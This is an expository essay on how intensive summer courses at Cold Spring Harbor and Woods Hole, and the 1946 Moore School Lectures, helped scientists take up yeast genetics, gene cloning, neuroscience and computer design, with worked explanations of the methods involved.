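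If a single gene causes the need for arginine, exactly two of the four colonies will need it. Looking at both nutrients together shows how close the two genes are. In a parental tetrad (P), two colonies need only arginine and two need only histidine, like the original strains. In a non-parental tetrad (N), two colonies need both nutrients and two need neither. A tetratype (T) has one colony of each of these four kinds. Genes on different chromosomes usually give P, N and T in the ratio 1:1:4. When the genes lie close together on one chromosome, P greatly outnumbers N, and the distance between them in map units is 50 × (T + 6N) ÷ (P + N + T). For example, 70 parental, 2 non-parental and 28 tetratype tetrads give a distance of 50 × (28 + 12) ÷ 100 = 20. The formula is accurate up to about 35 units.

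Separating the spores takes practice because the needle does not grip them. Its flat tip is about 40 micrometres across, eight times the width of a spore. When the tip approaches the jelly, a tiny column of water joins the two, and the spores disappear into it. The operator sweeps the needle sideways and down, hoping the spores stay in the water clinging to the tip. If they are no longer visible on the jelly, the move has probably worked, though it may take several attempts. To break up a cluster, the operator rests the needle beside it and taps the table. Sherman says the technique takes considerable patience, but most people can do it after a few days of practice. A three-week course had time for that, and an instructor could tell a beginner whether the problem was a badly made needle or clumsy handling.

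### Who moved to yeast?

Several of the 1970 students were established scientists. Frances Womack of Vanderbilt University had studied genetic recombination in phage T4 and later worked on a yeast enzyme. Julius Marmur, known for research on bacterial DNA, went on to study the genes that let yeast use the sugar maltose. James Haber had written a doctoral thesis in biochemistry on how the parts of a protein affect one another. He became a yeast geneticist and spent much of his career studying how cells repair broken DNA.

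Others already worked on yeast and took the course to learn genetics. Gottfried Schatz, a biochemist at Cornell, gave a course seminar on yeast mitochondria while enrolled as a student. Clinton Ballou, a carbohydrate chemist at the University of California, was soon using yeast mutants to work out the structure of the sugars on the cell's surface.

The course's best-known convert was Randy Schekman. As a doctoral student he studied how enzymes copy the DNA of small phages, then turned to cell membranes. The course introduced Schekman to yeast, according to *In Memoriam*, an obituary of Sherman by Liebman and Haber (2013). He used yeast mutants to find the genes that cells need to move proteins to their surface, and shared the 2013 Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine for this work.

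Sherman also helped people after they had left the course. He spent hours each week on the telephone solving colleagues' scientific problems and encouraged yeast researchers to share strains and materials.

Besides the course, the University of Washington in Seattle was an important way into yeast genetics, so one of Sherman's colleagues at Rochester was exaggerating in saying that almost everyone in the field had taken the course at some time. Hartwell had taken up yeast before the course existed, and in 1970 he lectured to its first students on his search for the genes that control cell division. Walton Fangman, who had studied bacterial chromosomes, joined the same department in 1967 and was attracted by yeast's small genome. Benjamin Hall began working on yeast there in 1969, after James Watson encouraged him. People with colleagues like these could learn from them all year round, so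 the course probably mattered more to someone like Womack, whose university was not a centre of yeast genetics.

### Cloning a gene in 1980

In 1978 Fink's laboratory showed how to put foreign DNA into yeast cells. Researchers could then replace a normal yeast gene with an altered copy and see what changed, but first they had to isolate the gene. Biologists who studied animals and plants also wanted to isolate genes.

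Cloning a gene means separating it from the rest of an organism's DNA and making bacteria copy it. Suppose a laboratory wanted the mouse gene for globin, part of the protein that carries oxygen in blood. The researchers cut mouse DNA into fragments with restriction enzymes, which recognise particular short sequences. They joined the fragments to the DNA of phage lambda and let the phages infect *E. coli*. Each plaque on the dish contained many copies of one mouse fragment, and the collection formed a "library" of the mouse's DNA.

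The researchers needed a probe to find the right plaque. Cells that make globin contain plenty of its messenger RNA, the working copy of the gene, so they made the probe by copying this RNA into radioactive DNA. They pressed a filter onto the dish to pick up a little DNA from every plaque, then soaked the filter in the probe, which stuck only to matching DNA. A dark spot on X-ray film marked the plaque to pick and grow.

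If each plaque in a library holds a fragment of 20,000 base pairs and the genome has 3 billion, any one plaque has a chance of about 1 in 150,000 of containing a given stretch of DNA. For a 99% chance of including that stretch, the library needs ln(0.01) ÷ ln(1 − 1/150,000), or about 690,000, plaques.

In 1977, Shirley Tilghman and her colleagues at the US National Institutes of Health cloned the mouse globin gene, the first complete mammalian gene to be cloned. Safety rules required them to wear protective clothing and work in a special containment laboratory, where they picked out tens of thousands of plaques. When the rules began to relax in 1978, most of this work could move to ordinary laboratories, and many more biologists wanted to learn it.

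### The courses of 1980 and 1981

Cold Spring Harbor already taught the cloning of bacterial genes in its Advanced Bacterial Genetics course. The course developed in the mid-1970s, after the arrival of cloning and the study of transposons, pieces of DNA that move around a genome. Johnston, in *Celebrating 60 Years of the Cold Spring Harbor Phage Course*, calls it the modern version of the phage course. The laboratory also taught methods for animal cells in a course on tumour viruses, but when Nancy Hopkins helped teach it in 1979, few people enrolled. She thought this was partly because most universities with a strong biology department could now teach the subject themselves. She argued that people could not learn how to clone the genes of animals and plants at their own universities.

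Hopkins wanted Tom Maniatis of Caltech to teach the new course because his laboratory was a leader in making gene libraries. Maniatis agreed and brought his postdoctoral researcher Ed Fritsch, who gathered the materials and adapted the protocols. The course received 172 applications for 16 places, more than any earlier Cold Spring Harbor course.

Students worked at the bench during the day and heard 21 lectures over the three weeks, about half at nine in the morning and the rest at eight in the evening. They made a gene library in phage lambda, screened plaques with radioactive probes and cloned DNA copies of messenger RNA. Helen Donis-Keller, one of the assistants, recalled that the experiments were hard to get working even with the experts in the room. The night before the first class, frayed wires in a piece of equipment started a fire that filled the teaching laboratory with smoke, and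 the staff stayed up late cleaning up.

Robert Waterston, a student that year, was already studying the genetics of the small worm *Caenorhabditis elegans*. He kept a meticulous notebook of the course and later became a leader in mapping the worm's genome and in the Human Genome Project. The course taught him to clone genes early, though he might well have learned anyway, since he was an able researcher whose work increasingly required it.

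Gert-Jan van Ommen applied from the Netherlands in 1980, was turned down, and got in the next year. He learned unpublished tricks for copying messenger RNA into DNA and for preparing the extract that packs DNA into phage particles. He thought the swimming, volleyball and barbecues between long hours of work also contributed to the course's success. Back home, he wrote a long report on everything he had learned and sent it to molecular biologists around the country, who were delighted with it. Waterston used what he learned mainly in his own research, while van Ommen's report also helped people who had never been to Cold Spring Harbor. It also shows that people with laboratory experience could learn a good deal from a written account of the course.

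### From course notes to *Molecular Cloning*

Watson, the laboratory's director, wanted to publish the methods as a book, as Cold Spring Harbor had done with its bacterial genetics courses. Maniatis and Fritsch wrote it with Joe Sambrook, a tumour virologist at the laboratory who had not taught the course. *Molecular Cloning: A Laboratory Manual* came out in July 1982 and reached far more people than the course, which took 16 students a summer. It sold 37,337 copies in 1983, more than all the press's other titles combined, and over 200,000 across its editions.

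Since 1979, a standard collection of methods for trained biochemists had included a volume on recombinant DNA written by the inventors of many of the techniques. Its chapters read more like review articles, and a reader might have to compare several to choose a method. Maniatis, Fritsch and Sambrook wrote for people with little experience of cloning and arranged the book roughly in the order of the work. They included basic skills that specialists would have taken for granted, such as growing a bacterial colony from a single cell.

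The book also explained enough of the biology behind each method for readers to work out why an experiment had failed. It described cloning in plasmids (small rings of bacterial DNA) as simple in principle, but listed the usual complications and gave separate advice on large fragments. A table showed which of four vectors, the DNA molecules that carry a fragment into bacteria, was best for each purpose. Drawings showed readers where to put their hands when pouring a gel or withdrawing purified phage from a tube, and photographs showed what a good result looked like. The book included measured plans from which a workshop could build equipment, and its plastic ring binding let it lie flat on the bench.

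Reviewers were impressed that the protocols nearly always worked. This suggests that much of the know-how of cloning could be written down once someone had tested the methods and thought about what a beginner would not know. When a cloning experiment fails, the cause is often a poor enzyme, the wrong conditions or an unsuitable plasmid, and an author can list these causes and their remedies. Tetrad dissection depends more on manual skill. Sherman expected readers to need days of practice even with his detailed, illustrated instructions.

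Most of the book's buyers had some laboratory experience or colleagues to ask. Many were working biologists who could already handle bacteria and measure small volumes. They could also buy enzymes and plasmids instead of making everything themselves. Laboratories wrote notes in the book's margins, and Donis-Keller later produced a separate manual for her group of about forty people. She found that even published protocols needed testing and adjusting before everyone could rely on them.

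The manual also went out of date quickly, whereas a course could change its experiments every summer. Its authors planned a second edition for 1984, but it did not appear until 1989, by which time biologists could copy DNA in a test tube using the polymerase chain reaction.

### Adding a technique or changing fields

Cloning spread widely because biologists could use it without changing fields. One developmental biologist who kept the manual on his bench in the late 1980s used it to look for genes that control muscle formation in frogs, which was already his subject. Even Waterston, whose research changed a great deal, kept working on the same worm.

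Moving to yeast was usually a larger step, because it meant adopting new strains, new methods and a new group of colleagues. Schekman also switched from studying the enzymes that copy DNA to studying how proteins move within cells. Ballou used yeast genetics as another way to study sugars. The later yeast course attracted many people in Ballou's position. Rutgers' *Why Scientists Care About Yeast*, written when the course was about 45 years old, describes students who wanted to bring yeast into their own laboratories' research. They worked 16-hour days and ran up to ten experiments at once.

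For most people who took it, the cloning course probably just saved time. The 156 people turned away in 1980 could apply again, as van Ommen did, or buy the manual two years later. A two-year delay could still matter to someone racing to clone a particular gene.

### The synthetic biology course

Cold Spring Harbor's course in synthetic biology, the design and construction of new genetic systems, began in 2013. It takes 16 students for two weeks. *Ten Years of the Synthetic Biology Summer Course at Cold Spring Harbor* (Haynes, Andrews and colleagues, 2024) describes a first week of one-day practical classes in the basic techniques. In the second week, students join two three-day projects based on the instructors' current research. Many of the experiments use cell extracts that can read DNA and make proteins without living cells. Results take hours instead of days, so beginners have time to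 make a mistake and try again.

In one exercise, students receive a plasmid that makes bacteria glow a moderate green. They may design up to five short pieces of DNA and have three or four days to produce the brightest bacteria they can. No single method is correct, so they have to choose techniques as well as carry them out.

Of the course's 143 students between 2013 and 2023, 58% were doctoral students. About 39% had a background in synthetic biology, bioengineering, or cell and molecular biology. The rest came from subjects including chemistry, physics, mathematics, computing and art, as well as the related field of biomedical science. The instructors usually choose people whose careers are well under way and try to support those already moving towards synthetic biology.

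By 2024, 43 of the 143 (30%) had taken jobs in industrial biotechnology and 16 (11%) had become university faculty. Haynes and colleagues suggest that the course makes people more competitive for selective posts, though they accept that many students may have stayed in the field because they were already interested in it. Doctoral students also normally move on to new jobs, and there are no figures for similar applicants who did not attend.

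Research that began on the course is better evidence of its influence. After a 2015 class on using cell extracts as sensors, one student helped develop a test for contaminants in water. Two instructors, Vincent Noireaux and Chase Beisel, published their first paper together after the course combined cell extracts with the gene-editing system CRISPR, which nobody had reported doing before.

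## Laboratory courses at Woods Hole

The Marine Biological Laboratory (MBL) ran its first summer course, in zoology, in 1888, the year it opened and 57 years before the phage course began. *The Global Challenge in Neuroscience Education and Training* (Nishi, Castañeda and colleagues, 2016) quotes the first annual report of the laboratory's founding director, Charles Otis Whitman, who thought that an active investigator made the best instructor. According to *Woods Hole Marine Biological Laboratory* (2018), teaching and research stayed closely linked as the laboratory grew, and many students returned in later years.

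Whitman's principle still affects what students do. They learn the basic techniques quickly and then, unlike students on most bench courses, spend much of their time on questions nobody has answered.

### The squid and the first nerve classes

Nerve cells signal with brief changes in the voltage across their outer membrane. Most nerve fibres are so thin that it is hard to get an electrode inside one, but the fibre that drives a squid's escape movement can be a millimetre across. That is about fifty times as wide as the thickest in the human body, so researchers can slide a wire along the inside. Squid are plentiful off Woods Hole in summer.

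In 1947 the biophysicist Kenneth Cole used squid fibres to develop the voltage clamp. This circuit holds the voltage across the membrane at a chosen value and measures the current needed to keep it there. Without a clamp, current through the membrane changes the voltage, which in turn changes the current, so cause and effect are hard to separate. Alan Hodgkin learned of the method from Cole at Woods Hole, then used it in England with Andrew Huxley to work out equations for the nerve impulse. Both the clamp and the equations became standard material in the Woods Hole courses.

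Lobsters and crayfish were useful because their muscles receive only a few nerve fibres, which are wide and easy to tell apart. Some excite the muscle and others inhibit it, so an experimenter can stimulate one kind and see which chemical it releases.

Stephen Kuffler, a physiologist who worked on these animals, started the laboratory's first experimental classes on the nervous system in 1963. According to MBL's *Stephen W Kuffler*, his Harvard colleagues David Potter and Edwin Furshpan taught the classes, and the students came from a range of disciplines.

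### The Neurobiology course

John Dowling and Michael Bennett founded the Neurobiology course in 1970, with Kuffler's programme as its forerunner. Dowling recalls in Harvard MCB's *Neurobiology in the Faculty of Arts & Sciences at Harvard* that he moved from Johns Hopkins University to Harvard the following year. Edward Kravitz of Harvard, a biochemist by training, co-directed the course from 1975 to 1978 and taught on it for about three decades. MBL's *Ed Kravitz* mentions his "Fruit Fly Fight Club", in which students analysed the behaviour of flies fighting in a glass chamber he had built.

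The neurobiology course takes at most 14 students, according to TUM's *Neurobiology Course at Marine Biological Laboratory (MBL)*. An abstract on Grantome, a database of research grants, describes about one teacher per student and 450 hours of hands-on instruction over eight weeks, or about 56 hours a week. The intended students include new faculty members moving into neuroscience.

The course has changed with the available techniques. Around 2007, its eight weeks were divided into three sections, on electrophysiology (the electrical study of cells), molecular neurobiology and microscopy. By 2016 there were four sections, and a new group of specialists arrived to teach about every two weeks. Students sequenced RNA and analysed the data themselves, recorded from cells, built advanced microscopes, and finished with short research projects that combined these methods. Nishi and colleagues stress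 that students designed every experiment with the faculty and never followed written laboratory exercises.

In 2026 the course lasted six weeks, from 1 June to 11 July, and had two sections, one on ion channels and circuits and one on imaging. Genomics no longer had its own section. According to MBL's *Neurobiology Course Syllabus 2026* (2026), a full day began with a two-hour lecture at 9 a.m. Students then spent nine hours in the laboratory, from 1:30 to 6 p.m. and from 7:30 p.m. to midnight. Most Sundays were free.

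The first section began with a lecture on the voltage clamp, followed by two days of short turns at each recording set-up. On the second evening the students formed project groups at an event called the "Jar of Destiny", and the next afternoon they started their own experiments. They showed early data over pizza after a week and presented their results two weeks after starting. The second section followed much the same pattern with microscopes. The students also built a float for the Fourth of July parade.

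### Recording from one nerve cell

Whole-cell recording is one of the first techniques students practise. Modern amplifiers and fine glass pipettes have made it possible to record this way from ordinary nerve cells, which are far smaller than the squid's giant fibre. The cell sits in a dish of salt solution under a microscope. A pipette with an opening one or two thousandths of a millimetre wide holds a salt solution similar to the fluid inside the cell. A silver wire connects this solution to an amplifier, and a second wire in the dish completes the circuit.

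The amplifier repeatedly applies a small test pulse of 5 millivolts (mV), and the screen shows the resulting current. Dividing the voltage by the current gives the resistance, which indicates what is happening at the tip, which is too small to see clearly. The figures below are typical.

| Step | What appears on the screen | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Lower the pipette into the dish, blowing gently to keep the tip clean | Each pulse produces a square step of 1 nanoamp (nA), so the resistance is 5 million ohms | A flat line suggests a blocked tip, an air bubble or a loose wire. A steady ripple at the frequency of the mains suggests poor earthing |
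| Touch the cell, stop blowing and suck gently | The step almost vanishes, to 0.005 nA or less, as the membrane seals against the glass. The resistance is now at least a billion ohms | Dirt on the tip or an unhealthy cell prevents a seal |
| Suck sharply to break the patch of membrane under the tip | Spikes appear at the start and end of each pulse as the whole cell membrane charges and discharges. Between them flows a steady 0.025 nA, for a resistance of 200 million ohms | Too much suction destroys the cell. Too little leaves the patch intact |
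| Stop the pulses, measure the voltage and inject 0.1 nA | The voltage rises from about −65 mV towards −45 mV, and the cell fires impulses lasting a millisecond or two | If the resting voltage creeps towards zero, the cell is leaking and probably dying |

The last step is a current clamp, in which the experimenter sets the current and measures the voltage. A voltage clamp does the reverse, holding the voltage at a chosen level and measuring the current. When a student steps the voltage from −70 mV to 0 mV, the current trace first dips as sodium ions rush into the cell, then rises above its starting level as potassium ions flow out. By repeating the step at many voltages, the student can plot how readily the channels for each ion open.

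The narrow opening between the pipette and the cell has a resistance, perhaps 10 million ohms, that causes a common error with no obvious mark on the trace. A current of 2 nA through it produces a voltage drop of 2 × 10 = 20 mV, so the membrane is that far from the voltage the student has set. Debris in the tip can double this error during an experiment. A newcomer working alone from a manual could spend weeks collecting data that look clean but are wrong, whereas an experienced instructor would check the resistance every few minutes and teach the student to do the same.

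### Neural Systems and Behavior

In 1978 the laboratory turned its original zoology course into Neural Systems and Behavior, a course on how groups of nerve cells produce an animal's behavior. The Grass Foundation provided start-up money and lent equipment. MBL's *Course History* describes the first students working around large salt-water tanks, in rooms built for research on marine animals. From 1979 the director, Ron Hoy, let students choose between two or three experimental modules at a time, and later directors kept this arrangement.

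*Enhancing graduate and post-doctoral training* describes an eight-week course for 20 students, divided into four two-week cycles, with more than 30 visiting faculty members over the summer. Everyone attends all the lectures, but each student works on only four of at least seven animals or nervous systems. One week of each cycle is for research that the students devise. According to Nishi and colleagues, students record from inside cells on their first evening, after an introduction to electronics, filters and amplifiers.

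A student might spend one cycle on the leech and another on the nerve cells that control a crab's stomach. This cluster of about thirty cells keeps producing its chewing rhythm after an experimenter moves it from the animal to a dish. Students can record from several of the cells, silence one or add a chemical, and see how the rhythm changes. Next they might study rhythm in an animal with a backbone, using the spinal cord of a zebrafish. The Neurobiology course uses many of the same techniques but concentrates on how molecules control individual nerve cells.

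This variety requires a lot of equipment. In the summer of 2016, manufacturers lent the laboratory's courses and researchers equipment worth $23 million. Public money has also helped with running costs. Grantome lists a grant of $157,302 from the US National Institute of Mental Health in the 2007 financial year, or about $7,900 for each of 20 students.

### Methods in Computational Neuroscience

James Bower and Christof Koch of Caltech started a computational neuroscience course in 1988. (Koch later helped to found the Telluride workshop.) The course lasts four weeks, and its students build mathematical models of nerve cells and networks. The 1992 class had 23 students, chosen from 37 applicants, so admission was much less competitive than for the first cloning course at Cold Spring Harbor. *Training in Methods in Computational Neuroscience* (Bower and Koch, 1992) lists two electrical engineers,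 a mathematician and a physics professor among the students, alongside biologists and a neurologist.

Each student had a networked workstation, which was expensive at the time. Visiting researchers gave three to five lectures each, and at least one assistant was in the computer room from noon until midnight. Tutorials covered linear algebra and probability for those who needed them, and others covered the biology of the nerve impulse. In earlier years students had complained that some lecturers talked mostly about their own research, so Bower and Koch gradually settled on speakers who would teach general methods.

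Most exercises built on Hodgkin and Huxley's equations. A cell membrane stores electric charge, and its voltage *V* changes at a rate equal to the net current divided by the membrane's capacitance *C*:

*C* × d*V*/d*t* = *I* − *g*(Na)(*V* − *E*(Na)) − *g*(K)(*V* − *E*(K)) − *g*(leak)(*V* − *E*(leak))

Here *I* is the current the experimenter injects. Each *g* measures how easily sodium, potassium or leaking ions cross the membrane, and each *E* is the voltage at which that flow would stop. The *g* values for sodium and potassium depend on the voltage and on how long it has lasted, so the equations have no simple solution, and a computer works forward in tiny time steps. If a cell has a capacitance of 100 picofarads and the net current is 0.1 nA, the voltage rises by 1 mV per millisecond. For a step of 0.01 milliseconds, the program adds 0.01 mV, recalculates the currents and repeats. To model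 a branching cell, students divided it into many small compartments and linked them with resistances.

Students also brought ideas from their old fields. In 1989 Ehud Ahissar of the Hebrew University proposed that the brain might interpret touch in the way an FM radio recovers sound, according to MBL's *Student Project Descriptions* (1989). A circuit in the radio keeps adjusting its own oscillation to match the incoming wave, and the size of the adjustments gives the signal. Ahissar published a developed version of the idea in 1998. Sharon Crook, the mathematician in the 1992 class, modelled a circuit that generates rhythmic movement. Five years later she and Bower co-wrote a paper on synchronised activity in networks of brain cells. Ahissar and Crook were already interested enough in computational neuroscience to spend a month on it, but the course gave Crook a chance to work with Bower.

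The course's simulation exercises also reached people who had not attended, through *The Book of GENESIS*, which Bower and Beeman developed from them. The book is a guide to GENESIS, the modelling program that most students used and that Bower had developed in his own laboratory. Nearly everyone in 1992 preferred GENESIS to its rival, NEURON, partly because it had more documentation and ready-made code.

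Later directors gave more time to projects, which took up most of the second half of the course. Directors have usually served in pairs for five years, according to the Fairhall Lab, whose head is a former director. In 2012 the students also built miniature rigs for recording from nerves, so theorists could see where the data came from. The 2026 course again lasted four weeks, from 24 July to 21 August.

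The laboratory offers a related course, Brains, Minds, and Machines, which combines neuroscience with cognitive science and artificial intelligence. In 2016 the first half covered learning and vision, and the second covered social cognition, hearing and language.

### A chemist on the Physiology course, 1962 and 1963

Jacques Loeb founded the Physiology course in the 1890s, long before the neuroscience courses began. In *One must reconstitute the functions of interest from purified proteins*, Spudich (2024) recalls spending the summers of 1962 and 1963 on the course while he was a chemistry student at the University of Illinois. The director, Woody Hastings, had already supervised his undergraduate research on light-producing organisms. By the second summer, Spudich was an assistant instructor.

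Hastings had brought together instructors from several disciplines, which was unusual in university departments at the time. Students measured physical properties of proteins that depend on the molecules' weight and shape. They also isolated bacterial mutants, worked out which nutrients each needed, and analysed the genes by transferring them between bacteria. Andrew Szent-Györgyi introduced Spudich to muscle research, and Shinya Inoué was teaching new ways to watch dividing cells under a light microscope.

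Spudich then began a doctorate in biochemistry at Stanford University, in a department so focused on purifying proteins that it had no microscope. He had learned about bacterial spores at Woods Hole, and helped his supervisor start a programme on them. After his doctorate, he spent a year on genetics and two on the structure of muscle, against his supervisor's advice. Most of his contemporaries would have spent a year in Europe on work similar to their doctoral research. Spudich credits the Woods Hole course with his decision. He later became known for experiments in which purified muscle proteins produce movement outside the cell.

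He wrote this account about sixty years later, knowing how his career had turned out. He was a chemist who had already published biological research, so he was moving into biology before he arrived. The course probably influenced how many methods he learned and his interest in muscle more than it influenced whether he became a biologist.

### Physicists and biologists at the same bench

Physicists, engineers and mathematicians had long attended the Physiology course, but their numbers were fairly haphazard. In 2004 the directors began choosing about half of its roughly 28 students from cell biology and half from the physical and computational sciences. Vale, DeRisi and colleagues (2012) describe the result in *Interdisciplinary Graduate Training in Teaching Labs*, published in *Science*. The course ran for seven weeks, six days a week and about 14 hours a day.

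The course opened with a six-day "boot camp", with two days each of biochemistry, microscopy and programming. Computer scientists dissected the parts of a squid's brain that process vision and purified proteins from them. Biologists wrote code to find structures in images of cells, or used differential equations to describe how populations grow. Two days were too few for anyone to become skilled, but the aim was for students to see what the other methods could do and to be willing to use them later.

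Students spent the remaining 36 working days on research, in three modules of 12 days. The faculty brought ideas they had usually never tested in their own laboratories, and prepared materials such as cell lines in advance. Two to four students from different backgrounds took on each project and could change its direction. After 11 days of experiments and analysis, the students presented their results.

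Mixed groups gave each student a reason to learn from the others. A physicist used to combining observations with a model had to learn to set up a controlled experiment on living material, where many things can vary at once. A biologist who wanted to know whether a result was more than chance had someone at the same bench who could write a simulation to check. Vale and colleagues thought that fear of looking ignorant keeps many scientists out of new fields. Their students could watch well-known professors struggle with a computer program or an unfamiliar microscope, which presumably made the students' own mistakes less embarrassing.

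Two universities adapted the format. The University of California, San Francisco, gave new doctoral students a week-long boot camp followed by team research. In one exercise, students built a fluorescence microscope from lenses and basic parts, then used it to study single cells. Caltech started a one-week course that also attracted professors and journal editors. Vale and colleagues argued that a university could run such a course without a special teaching building if it cleared the timetable for a few weeks.

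### P granules

The best-known discovery linked to the Physiology course concerns P granules, small clumps of RNA and protein in the embryo of the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans*. They are first spread through the single-celled embryo but gather at its rear end before it divides. The rear cell inherits them and eventually gives rise to the worm's eggs and sperm. Biologists did not know what the granules were physically or exactly how they gathered at one end.

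Anthony Hyman, a cell biologist from Dresden, taught on the course in 2008. Clifford Brangwynne, a postdoctoral researcher in his laboratory who had trained in materials science and applied physics, worked with him. Under the microscope, they and their students saw the granules behave like drops of liquid. Two granules that touched merged and became round again. Granules attached to a cell's nucleus could spread over its surface and drip off it when pushed.

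Brangwynne's background was useful here because physicists have a simple rule for merging drops. The time they take to become round is roughly their viscosity times their size, divided by their surface tension. The researchers estimated a viscosity of about 1 pascal-second, a thousand times that of water, and a surface tension of about a millionth of a newton per metre. For a drop a thousandth of a millimetre across, this gives (1 × 10⁻⁶) ÷ 10⁻⁶ = 1 second, whereas a solid clump of the same size would keep its shape.

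The liquid behaviour also explained how the granules gather at one end of the embryo. They dissolve at the front, while their ingredients condense into new drops at the rear. Brangwynne, Hyman and colleagues, including David Courson, a student on the course, published the finding in *Science* in 2009. Many biologists have since looked for similar droplets in other cells.

Hyman's laboratory already studied worm embryos and employed a physicist, so it might well have made the discovery in Dresden a little later. That summer, Hyman and Brangwynne had several weeks with few other duties, along with good microscopes and students who were free to follow up something odd. Courson was able to take part in research that would have been hard to join from outside.

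### What former students report

The broadest data on Woods Hole students come from an MBL survey of former research-course students, completed in 2016. It drew 612 replies, a response rate of 56%. Of those who replied, 99% called the experience transformative or highly worthwhile, and 95% agreed that it had helped build their confidence in learning new techniques. Nishi, who reported these results with seven course directors, was an MBL employee, and the laboratory paid the directors for their work on the courses. People with happy memories may also have been more likely to answer, but even if everyone who did not reply had been disappointed, more than half of those surveyed would still have thought highly of their course.

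The survey results do not include the number of former students who changed fields. Nishi and colleagues report that postdoctoral researchers and assistant professors from pure mathematics, physics, computer science and engineering join the neuroscience courses every year, but give no numbers. Some established scientists come from distant fields. In the Node's *The Woods Hole Embryology Experience* (2018), a professor of theoretical and computational biophysics says he felt lucky that the directors of the laboratory's Embryology course had taken a chance on him.

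In surveys over five years, more than 97% of the laboratory heads whose trainees took Neural Systems and Behavior agreed that the course was valuable and had helped their own research. The course's summary of the results omits the number of replies and the response rate. Most of the laboratory heads also probably expected the course to be worthwhile, since they had let their trainees leave for eight weeks to take it.

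The figures for the Physiology course give more detail about what students did next. Vale and colleagues, who included several of its directors, found that 78 of 176 students polled (44%) had continued to work on an experiment or question they first encountered there. Between 2005 and 2012, 23 research papers and 59 conference abstracts listed the course in their authors' affiliations or acknowledgements. The course took about 28 students a year, so this is roughly one paper for every ten students, even though the course told them not to aim for publishable results.

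## The Moore School Lectures on electronic computers

The Moore School Lectures taught engineers and mathematicians how to design electronic computers. They ran for eight weeks in Philadelphia in July and August 1946 and, unlike the courses at Cold Spring Harbor and Woods Hole, involved almost no practical work. Most of the lectures were about machines that nobody had built yet. Several students then went home and helped to build electronic computers, so the course is a useful test of whether newcomers must practise a field's methods to learn them.

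### Eight weeks in Philadelphia

The Moore School of Electrical Engineering at the University of Pennsylvania built the ENIAC, the first general-purpose electronic computer, for the US Army during the war. After the machine's public unveiling in February 1946, engineers from America and Britain kept asking to see it, so the dean proposed a course for all of them at once. According to the University of Manchester's *The 1946 Moore School Lectures and a Digest of the Final Lectures*, the staff began planning less than two months before the first lecture. The Army and Navy sponsored the course, which cost about $8,600.

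By then the ENIAC team had broken up. J. Presper Eckert and John Mauchly, ENIAC's chief designers, had left in March after a dispute over patents and started a company. The mathematician John von Neumann, a consultant to the project, was planning a computer of his own at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, and two other members of the team had joined him. All of them came back to lecture. Eckert and Mauchly received $1,200 each, and most of the others received $50 a lecture plus travel expenses.

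The school invited 28 students from 20 organisations, all experienced engineers or mathematicians. Fifteen worked for American government or military bodies and six for the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Two came from Britain. Some people attended without an invitation, including Jay Forrester of MIT and Cuthbert Hurd, who taught at a small college in Pennsylvania. Two of the MIT students shared their places with colleagues, who took turns to attend.

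On a typical day the students heard one or two lectures in the morning and held informal seminars in the afternoon. The University of Manchester's *Moore School Computer Course 1946* lists 48 lectures, including eight on numerical methods and others on adding circuits, multipliers, memory, magnetic recording, printers and instruction codes. The last week and a half mainly covered designs for complete machines. Eckert gave eleven lectures, one of them jointly. The organisers had meant to leave out the ENIAC, whose design was already out of date, but it was the only electronic computer the students could look at. The students insisted on covering it, and the staff added several lectures.

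A technician recorded many of the lectures on magnetic wire, but the recorder often broke down. The school published the first 21 lectures in late 1947 and the rest on 30 June 1948. The last fifteen lectures dealt with instruction codes and complete machines, and the published volumes contain no record of six of them.

### Storing the program with the data

The ENIAC contained 18,000 vacuum tubes, which did the work transistors do now, but it could store only 20 numbers. To give it a new problem, operators had to plug cables between its units and set switches, which could take hours. Its planned successor, the EDVAC, would avoid this by storing a program's instructions as coded numbers in the same memory as the data.

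There were good practical reasons to keep instructions and data in the same electronic memory. An electronic machine that read its instructions from paper tape would spend most of its time waiting for the tape. *To the First Generation*, a history of early computers, adds that problems differ in their mix of instructions and data, so if each had its own memory, one would often have unused space.

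A machine that stores its instructions as numbers can also do arithmetic on them. Suppose a programmer wants the sum of 100 numbers in memory locations 200 to 299. The programmer could write 100 separate additions. A shorter program uses the instruction "add the number in location 200", followed by an instruction that adds 1 to the first, turning it into "add the number in location 201". The machine repeats this sequence until it has added the number in location 299. This program needs about ten instructions instead of a hundred, and the same ten could add up a thousand numbers if the programmer changed the stopping point.

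All this required a much larger memory than the ENIAC's. In 1945 von Neumann had set out the team's ideas in his *First Draft of a Report on the EDVAC*, which estimated that a versatile computer would need about 250,000 binary digits of storage. At one or more vacuum tubes per digit, that would have cost millions of dollars.

### A memory made of sound

Eckert's solution was the mercury delay line, which he knew from wartime radar. A crystal at one end of a tube of mercury turns an electrical pulse into a burst of sound. The sound travels along the tube to a second crystal, which turns it back into a pulse. An amplifier restores the pulse's shape, and a wire carries it back to the first crystal. A pulse represents 1 and a gap represents 0, so a pattern of digits can circulate for as long as the power stays on.

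Sound travels through mercury at about 1,450 metres per second, so a pulse takes one millisecond to reach the far end of a delay line 1.45 m long. If the machine sends one digit every microsecond (a millionth of a second), the line holds 1,000 digits at once, 1.45 mm apart. An electrical signal would cover the same distance in about five billionths of a second, so not even one digit would fit. The line needs only a few vacuum tubes, for its amplifier and switches.

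The drawback is that the machine cannot read a digit until it comes out of the tube. The wait averages half a millisecond and is at most one millisecond. An addition needs one instruction and one number, so if their positions are random, the machine waits about a millisecond in total. To change a digit, the machine blocks the old pulse as it emerges and sends a new one round.

### Wilkes and the EDSAC

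Maurice Wilkes of Cambridge University studied the upper atmosphere with radio waves before the war and worked on radar during it. In September 1945 he took charge of the university's Mathematical Laboratory, whose task was to develop computing methods and equipment. Wilkes recalls in Anderson's *An Interview with Maurice Wilkes* that he stayed up all night reading a borrowed copy of von Neumann's report. A few weeks later, a telegram invited him to Philadelphia.

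Wilkes had trouble getting a place on a ship and did not arrive until mid-August, when about 40 of the 48 lectures were over. According to The Independent's *Maurice Wilkes*, he decided he had missed little of consequence. He was probably right, because he already knew a good deal about electronics and numerical methods, and he was in time for the detailed designs. On 28 August a Moore School engineer described a version of the EDVAC that, like the machine Wilkes went on to build, worked in binary, handled digits one after another and stored them in mercury.

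Wilkes also got to know Eckert and Mauchly and visited other American computing groups. Sailing home on the *Queen Mary*, he began to sketch a computer, the EDSAC. In Hally's *Maurice Wilkes Interview*, recorded in 2004, he says he was gradually realising that he could start with his own laboratory's resources, despite the enormous scale of the American projects. He took home no drawings of the EDVAC, and doubted that a detailed design existed outside Eckert's head.

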